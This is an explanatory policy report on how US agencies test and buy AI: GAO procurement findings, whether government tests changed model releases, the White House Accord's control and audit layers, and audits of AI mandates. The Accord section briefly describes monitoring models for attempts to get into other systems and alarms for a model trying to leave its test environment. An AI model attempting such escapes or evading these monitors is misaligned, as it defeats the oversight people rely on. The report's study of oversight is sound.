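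A buyer also needs a right to see how an agent reached its answer. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher, told the Associated Press that an agent can book the correct flight and still make a huge mistake on the way. The contract should therefore give the buyer access to logs as well as outputs. It should also state what happens after a failed test, because a buyer with no right to a repair, a refund or an end to the contract may still have to pay for a system it knows is bad.

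### What GAO found in 13 purchases

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases at GSA and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, including 44 contracts and agreements. GAO chose the cases for variety, so they can't show how common a problem is across government. But officials at all four agencies, and at Commerce, said they had trouble deciding how to test AI before and after awarding a contract. NIST officials told GAO that no well-defined universal tests exist, because AI services vary so much.

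| Purchase | Testing | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Maven, which finds possible military targets in images | Small contracts with several suppliers, to try their products | Larger purchases came after the trials |
| USAi | Reliability tests before multi-year contracts, and repeated tests of new versions | GSA can compare versions over time |
| FEMA's tool for drafting disaster plans | An existing contract gave no right to require tests after the award | FEMA could not make the supplier test improvements |
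| FEMA's damage assessment from aerial images | Staff found that the model confused types of dwelling | Nobody recorded it, and FEMA continued with the supplier for another 12 months |
| SoKat, which looked for signs of suicide risk in veterans' survey answers | VA judged the improvement too small for the cost | VA retired it before full use, without recording the lessons |

SoKat is the clearest case of an evaluation stopping a system. But VA was also buying other suicide prevention tools, and the people buying them could have used what the SoKat team learned. FEMA, the federal disaster agency, had retired both of its tools by February 2026, so the lessons it didn't document may be hard to recover.

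Time pressure and a lack of expertise explain some of the failures. FEMA used an existing contract for its planning tool because a new one would have missed its deadlines, and so gave up the chance to add its own testing terms. Officials buying a VA system that helps assess benefit claims struggled to set criteria for choosing a supplier because they had too few technical experts. The housing ministry would face the same problem with its chatbot.

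OMB's purchasing memorandum, M-25-22, encourages agencies to test products before awarding a contract and to keep monitoring them afterwards. For independent tests, it advises using data that the supplier can't see and that closely resemble the data the product will handle in real use. The ministry's held-back claims would fit that description.

GSA's repeated tests help it decide whether a new version is worth a much higher price. Suppose the ministry tries two versions of its chatbot on 795 held-back claims (the numbers here are invented). The new version gets 32 claims right that the old one gets wrong, the old version gets 16 right that the new one gets wrong, and they do equally well on the rest. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3 per cent of the time, so the improvement is probably real. The net gain is 16 claims, or 2 per cent of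 the total. If the new version costs 8p more per claim, the ministry would pay an extra £8,000 for 100,000 claims and get about 2,000 more of them right, which is about £4 for each additional correct claim. An appeal against a wrong refusal would almost certainly cost more than £4.

GAO recommended that all four agencies require staff to record lessons from AI purchases and send them to a shared repository run by GSA, and all four agreed. The repository would be more useful if agencies included failed tests, which suppliers have no reason to advertise.

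### Did a government test change a release?

To show that a test changed a release, we would need to know what the testers found, whom they told and what the developer did differently. The public record rarely contains all three.

| Case | What changed | Evidence that a government test caused it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's repairs in 2025 | OpenAI fixed flaws that CAISI had found, within one business day | Fairly strong, though it comes from OpenAI |
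| UK AISI's findings on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable | Developers listed the vulnerabilities in their published accounts | Strong that testers found flaws, weaker on what developers changed |
| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic took both models offline | Weak: a report by Amazon researchers triggered the controls |
| Return of Fable 5 | Anthropic added a new safeguard and the government lifted its controls | Moderate: CAISI tested the safeguard, but negotiations also mattered |
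| Limited preview of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI delayed the public launch at the White House's request | Weak: no published test result explains the request |

The repairs are the best evidence that test results influence decisions. A developer has some reason to exaggerate how well it works with government, but when it reports a specific flaw and a quick repair, it also admits that its own staff missed something. Repairs disrupt a developer less than a delayed launch does, so we should expect them to be more common.

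The suspension in June is the most dramatic case, but it provides the weakest evidence that testing affects decisions. CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, and its director was reportedly briefed on the model's abilities. Yet Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, in which the evaluations had little effect. The Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* credits negotiations with the gradual return of access. CAISI's favourable view of the new safeguard may have helped to end the suspension, but the report of that view comes from Anthropic.

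Secrecy makes this record hard to interpret. A developer might have postponed a model after a bad result without anyone outside knowing. Officials could also claim that their tests prevented a disaster without having to show which test did. A short public note after each release, listing how many serious flaws were reported and how many were repaired, would resolve much of this uncertainty without revealing how any attack worked.

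### The Accord's outside auditors

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a one-page White House Accord that relies mainly on checks the companies arrange themselves. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor models during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats and attempts to get into other systems.
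- An internal team makes sure that the controls work and fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate properly.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the team and the auditor.

At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, according to Reuters. They also committed to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committees meet by then. The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are standards to audit against. The signatories are to meet regularly to establish standards, so the audited companies will help decide what counts as a pass.

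The Accord is voluntary and suggests only that it may make sense "over time" to put its steps into law. Illinois has already passed a law requiring safety audits, and California enacted a process for validating AI auditors in October. As of early November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies' compliance with the Accord.

Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if companies set up their own evaluation systems or hire outside evaluators. It has a role partly because auditing a company's controls is different from testing its model. An auditor can confirm that an alarm sounds when a model tries to leave its test environment, but this doesn't show whether the model could help someone make a nerve agent. Most private auditors lack the classified knowledge to find that out, and the company being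 audited chooses and pays its auditor.

Auditors and CAISI could usefully divide the work. Auditors could examine a company's controls year-round, which CAISI has too few staff to do, while CAISI tested the models and rechecked a sample of the auditors' findings. National Law Review reports that the October guidance from CAISI, the NSA and CISA already recommends independent outside auditors as part of preparing for incidents. But the Accord's four layers include no government tester, and Meta and Nvidia have signed it without announcing a testing agreement with CAISI. Both companies could meet every December and January deadline without giving CAISI a model to test.

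## Checking whether the mandates were carried out

The White House said in spring 2024 that agencies had completed everything Order 14110 required of them in its first 180 days. Researchers at Stanford could confirm 71 per cent of those requirements. Both may be right, because "completed" can mean anything from publishing a plan to changing what the government does.

### Four questions

Four questions help to judge whether an agency has carried out a duty. Suppose the ministry has to build a testbed for its housing-benefit chatbot:

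1. Did the agency issue the required document? The ministry publishes a plan for the testbed.
2. Does the promised thing exist and work? An auditor plants a known fault in the chatbot, and the testbed catches it.
3. Does anyone use it? The logs show that staff test every new version.
4. Has it changed a decision? The ministry delays an update because the new version turned away too many valid claims.

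The last question is the hardest to answer, because a good test often supports what officials already planned to do. In those cases, the auditor can check whether officials had the result before they decided, and whether they had said in advance what result would keep them from going ahead.

Official reports of completion usually answer only the first question, partly because of how presidents and Congress write the duties. Most duties are to issue guidance, develop a plan or launch an initiative, so an agency can fulfill them by publishing a document. Deadlines of 30 to 270 days also pass before many people could have used a new testbed. Another agency often holds the evidence of use, so CAISI, for example, can't easily know whether a purchasing officer read its report.

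*Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a paper on AI governance, notes that outside researchers studying implementation have also mostly examined one kind of output or one stage of the process.

### The 2022 Stanford study

Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) made the first systematic audit of American AI mandates in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*. They split Order 13859, Order 13960 and the AI in Government Act into 45 requirements, then searched in October and November 2022 for public proof that each had been carried out. When the wording was ambiguous, they gave agencies the benefit of the doubt.

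| Mandate | Requirements | Confirmed as done | Not done | Could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 13859 (2019) | 23 | 9 | 1 | 13 |
| Order 13960 (2020) | 16 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| AI in Government Act (2020) | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 45 | 12 | 7 | 26 |

These counts are calculated from the study's percentages. Its text gives 11 confirmed requirements, but 12 is the only number that matches the stated 27 per cent and brings the total to 45. The study's summary gives the share as "fewer than 40 percent", which is true but makes it sound higher than it was.

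Agencies complied least with the statute, missing all four of its requirements that had deadlines, including those for OMB guidance on agencies' use of AI and a new job category for AI specialists. They complied better with the two orders where these set a deadline for a specific product, though many products were late. OMB published its memorandum on regulating AI about 16 months after the deadline.

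That memorandum required agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans for how they would approach AI. Only five of the 41 agencies that were probably covered had done so. The Energy Department wrote "None" in every section of its plan, while the health department listed 11 relevant statutes and more than 30 collections of AI-related information. An auditor who checks only whether an agency published a plan would count the two equally.

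The rate of compliance with the inventory requirement depends on which agencies the order covered. Lawrence and colleagues found no inventory for 76 per cent of the 220 agencies and sub-agencies that it might have covered. Some of those may have had no AI to report, so the researchers also looked at 49 agencies known to use machine learning, and 47 per cent of them had not published an inventory either. Published inventories could also be incomplete. Customs and Border Protection had a public website about its face recognition system for travellers, but its department's inventory omitted the system.

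The study relied on public material, so the 26 uncertain requirements could include work that agencies finished without announcing it. Agencies may therefore have carried out anywhere from 27 to 84 per cent of the requirements. But the possibility of unannounced work does little to excuse missing plans and inventories, because agencies had a duty to publish those. The study also gives every requirement equal weight and doesn't compare AI with other policy fields, so it can't show that agencies handle AI mandates worse than other mandates.

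Eight agencies posted inventories or explanations after the researchers released their findings as a white paper, Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America’s AI Strategy* (2022), so the audit itself may have had some effect. The researchers welcomed the postings but warned that agencies might start to treat publication as the goal.

### Agencies that did not know their duties

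The Stanford researchers had to estimate which 41 agencies owed a plan. They asked a member of the White House committee responsible for the list but got no answer. Some of the agencies were also unsure.

In December 2023 GAO recommended that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) tell agencies whether they counted as "implementing agencies" with regulatory authority over AI. OSTP refused, arguing that Order 13859 required it and the committee to decide which agencies qualified, but did not require anyone to inform them. GAO later repeated the recommendation because some agencies had said they did not know they had been designated and so were unsure what they had to do, according to FedScoop's *OSTP, GAO still differ on informing agencies of implementing status on AI*.

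OSTP may well have read the order correctly, but GAO had the better practical argument. An agency can't carry out a duty it doesn't know it has, and without the list an auditor can't tell whether an agency failed to comply or was exempt.

The recommendation was one of 35 that GAO made to 19 agencies in the same report. According to GAO, agencies had implemented four of them by July 2025, none of which was addressed to OSTP. One of the four was the personnel office's review of rotation programmes, which Trump had ordered in 2020. Government auditors can ask for documents that academics never see, but they still need officials to cooperate. Officials from OMB and OSTP declined to meet GAO for its 2025 review, although OSTP sent written comments.

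### Order 14110 by three measures

The White House reported progress on Order 14110 much more openly than earlier administrations had on their own orders. In January 2024 it said that agencies were on track and that some had finished early. Government Executive's *Agencies are on track with AI executive order deadlines, White House says* (2024) reports that the early work included a new Energy Department office to coordinate AI and an OMB request for public comments. These are first steps and don't show that anyone had built or tested anything.

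Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) independently tracked the order's 150 requirements. Its researchers marked a requirement as implemented only if they found public evidence beyond the White House's fact sheets. The results at 90 and 180 days come from HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* and two more detailed updates.

| Requirements due and claimed as complete | At 90 days | At 180 days |
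|---|---|---|
| Total | 21 | 69 |
| Confirmed as implemented | 11 (52%) | 49 (71%) |
| In progress | 8 (38%) | 11 (16%) |
| No conclusive evidence | 2 (10%) | 9 (13%) |

Agencies had implemented 54 of the executive order's 150 requirements, or 36 per cent, 180 days after it was issued, according to Stanford HAI's *Tracking the U.S. AI Executive Order*. Completion was 71 or 100 per cent by other counts, depending on whose evidence is accepted and whether the total includes requirements that were not yet due.

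The White House and Stanford HAI disagreed about the status of developers' duty to report their red-team results. In January 2024 the White House said that the Commerce Department had used the Defense Production Act to compel the reports. Stanford HAI marked the duty as in progress, because Commerce had not said which companies had to comply and would have to keep collecting and examining their reports. Stanford HAI's judgement was more useful, since a legal demand achieves little until companies submit their reports and someone reads them.

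In September 2024 GAO reported a more favourable result for a different part of the order, finding that agencies had fully implemented all 13 of the management and personnel requirements it examined. It had chosen requirements with clear expectations for what agencies should have done by March 2024. The finding is good evidence that agencies can meet clear administrative duties on time, but weak evidence of whether they built the test tools in section 4.1.

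Reading the documents that agencies submit can considerably change an assessment of their compliance. OMB's 2024 memorandum required agencies to publish plans for complying with it, and Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* examined the 42 plans that agencies filed. Twenty-five agencies reported that they were developing internal guidance on generative AI. Only 14 plans specified safeguards and oversight, and nine explained how the safeguards worked.

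This evidence does not show whether the Energy Department produced the testbed plan that section 4.1(b) required. The plan was due on 26 July 2024, but HAI's researchers last updated their tracker on 18 June and abandoned it after Trump revoked the order. Their entry for the plan lists no status from the White House, the department or outside sources. The plan's status is therefore unknown, and the blank entry is not evidence that the department failed to produce it.

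There is more evidence for NIST's part of section 4.1. NIST lists several products against its duties on benchmarks, red-teaming and testing environments: the Dioptra software, the ARIA programme, a challenge for generative AI and draft guidance on the misuse of models. But in the same account, NIST says it has still to create some of the test environments. It had produced something for each duty by the deadline, and for testing environments this was software that people could download and run themselves.

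### The Action Plan after one year

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 made recommendations without deadlines, so agencies could hardly be late. Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked all 103 of them against public evidence up to 27 August 2026:

| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 7 | 7% |
| Partly implemented | 54 | 52% |
| In progress | 9 | 9% |
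| Not publicly verifiable | 33 | 32% |

The think tank fairly concludes that most of the recommendations have made progress. But it counts a recommendation as completed when the administration has produced a public administrative output, so even the top category is mainly evidence on the first question. Its review found plenty of guidance, requests for information and new programmes, but much less evidence that agencies had trained workers or improved their purchasing. Departments made the most progress on recommendations they could satisfy by issuing a document.

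Evaluation did better than most areas. The Wilson Center treats CAISI's reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 as proof of a working evaluation function, since a single report could have been a one-off. It found no public record of how agencies use the findings when they buy AI or protect infrastructure, and suggests that industry confusion about what benchmarks mean could explain this. A simpler explanation is that nobody requires purchasing officers to record whether a CAISI report affected a decision, so there would be no record even if some reports had.

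The National Science Foundation has funded testbeds for fields including agriculture, transport, disaster response and wireless systems. The review gives no usage figures for these testbeds, but it reports that the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a programme that shares computing and data with researchers, has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students. Those figures answer the third question for access to computing but provide little evidence about testing.

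### The deadlines in Order 14409

The June 2026 order gave the Treasury until 2 July to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's testimony, reported in FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). The first public sign of the clearinghouse was an announcement that Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported on 15 July. By 21 July it had launched as Gold Eagle, according to PYMNTS's *White House Launches ‘Gold Eagle’ AI Cybersecurity Initiative* (2026).

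Officials may have formed the group before they announced it. Even if they didn't, a delay of two or three weeks is short compared with the 16 months OMB took to produce its memorandum on regulating AI. Funding is a greater concern. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the Treasury made no specific request to fund the clearinghouse in fiscal 2027. To judge whether the clearinghouse works, auditors would need to know how many flaws its members have confirmed and how quickly they have distributed patches.

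The classified benchmark and the voluntary framework were due on 1 August. The White House said it had finished the framework on time but kept the contents private. It also would not disclose who had seen the framework, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

Outsiders can't fully answer even the first question about this duty, because they can't tell a thin framework from a detailed one that officials are keeping secret. Semafor's opinion article *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* suggests that the government may have very little to hide yet, because this kind of testing is at such an early stage.

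There is some evidence that a developer has used the process. According to CBS News, Sam Altman said in early September that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review, and he called the process "productive". He also mentioned working with safety institutes in the United States and Britain, so the review could have taken place partly or wholly under CAISI's older arrangement. Neither the government nor the companies have to say who took part or what the reviewers found.

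The order also required the personnel office to expand the Tech Force's route for cybersecurity specialists by 1 August. The programme had brought in just ten people by late May, according to Defense One (2026). The office could meet its deadline by opening more posts without filling them, so the number of specialists who have since started work would be a better measure.

### Europe and Britain

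The European Court of Auditors looked beyond documents when it examined the EU's testing facilities in 2024, so its findings on funding, construction and publicity mostly help answer the second and third questions. The Commission's count of users also helps answer the third, although it treats a company that tested a product for months the same as one that came once for advice. To answer the fourth, someone would have to ask users whether they changed or abandoned a product after testing it.

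UK AISI exists, and its work reaches developers. The best evidence that it changes decisions is still that developers have credited it in their own publications with finding vulnerabilities. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, would be well placed to compare those publications with the institute's private records.

### Nine duties compared

In this table "unknown" means only that evidence is missing. The agency may have done the work.

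| Duty | Document issued? | Exists and works? | Used? | Changed a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies' plans on regulating AI (Order 13859, 2019) | By 5 of 41 agencies in 2022 | Partly; one said "None" throughout | Unknown | Unknown |
| Use-case inventories (Order 13960, 2020) | Yes, by most large agencies | Partly; many entries have gaps | Yes, by auditors, researchers and journalists | Unknown |
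| OMB guidance on agencies' AI (AI in Government Act, 2020) | Yes, more than two years late | Yes, in a revised version | Yes | Yes; agencies retired some high-impact uses in 2026 |
| NIST test tools and guidance (Order 14110, 2023) | Yes, some as drafts | Yes | ARIA yes; little sign of Dioptra in government testing | Unknown |
| Energy Department testbed plan (Order 14110, 2023) | Unknown | Testbeds exist, mostly for other work | Yes, including by other agencies | Unknown |
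| CAISI evaluations (Action Plan, 2025) | Yes | Yes | By developers; unknown for agencies | Developers repaired flaws; unknown for agencies |
| Investment in testbeds (Action Plan, 2025) | Yes | Yes, at least in part | Little evidence yet | Unknown |
| Cyber clearinghouse (Order 14409, due 2 July 2026) | Launched by 21 July | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Benchmark and review framework (Order 14409, due 1 August 2026) | Framework yes, says the White House; benchmark unknown | Unknown | Possibly, by OpenAI | Unknown |

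The steps need not happen in order. The Energy Department has testbeds whether or not it finished the plan for them, so an auditor who looked only for the plan would miss the testbeds, which matter more. The Treasury's clearinghouse could launch promptly but get little use.

Only two duties are known to have affected decisions, and in both cases someone had a reason to act. OMB directed agencies to stop any high-impact use that lacked the required safeguards by a fixed date, and developers had products to protect. Nobody has to act when NIST releases a tool or an agency opens a testbed, so any effects of these tools and testbeds will be harder to find.

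### Writing duties that auditors can check

Lawrence and colleagues recommend that mandates state which agencies they cover, which AI they cover and how to interpret an agency's silence. OMB has dealt with the last point for inventories by requiring agencies without AI to say so. The Wilson Center suggests that Congress require a regular public report on each of the Action Plan's recommendations.

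Those reports would be more informative if each duty had a second deadline, about a year after the first, for evidence that the work was being used. For its testbeds, the Energy Department could have published an unclassified summary of its plan by day 270. A year later, it could have reported how many models its staff had tested for the threats in the order, and for which agencies. It could also have listed the decisions that drew on the results, or stated that there were none. If the details were secret, GAO auditors with clearances could check whether the department's account was accurate.
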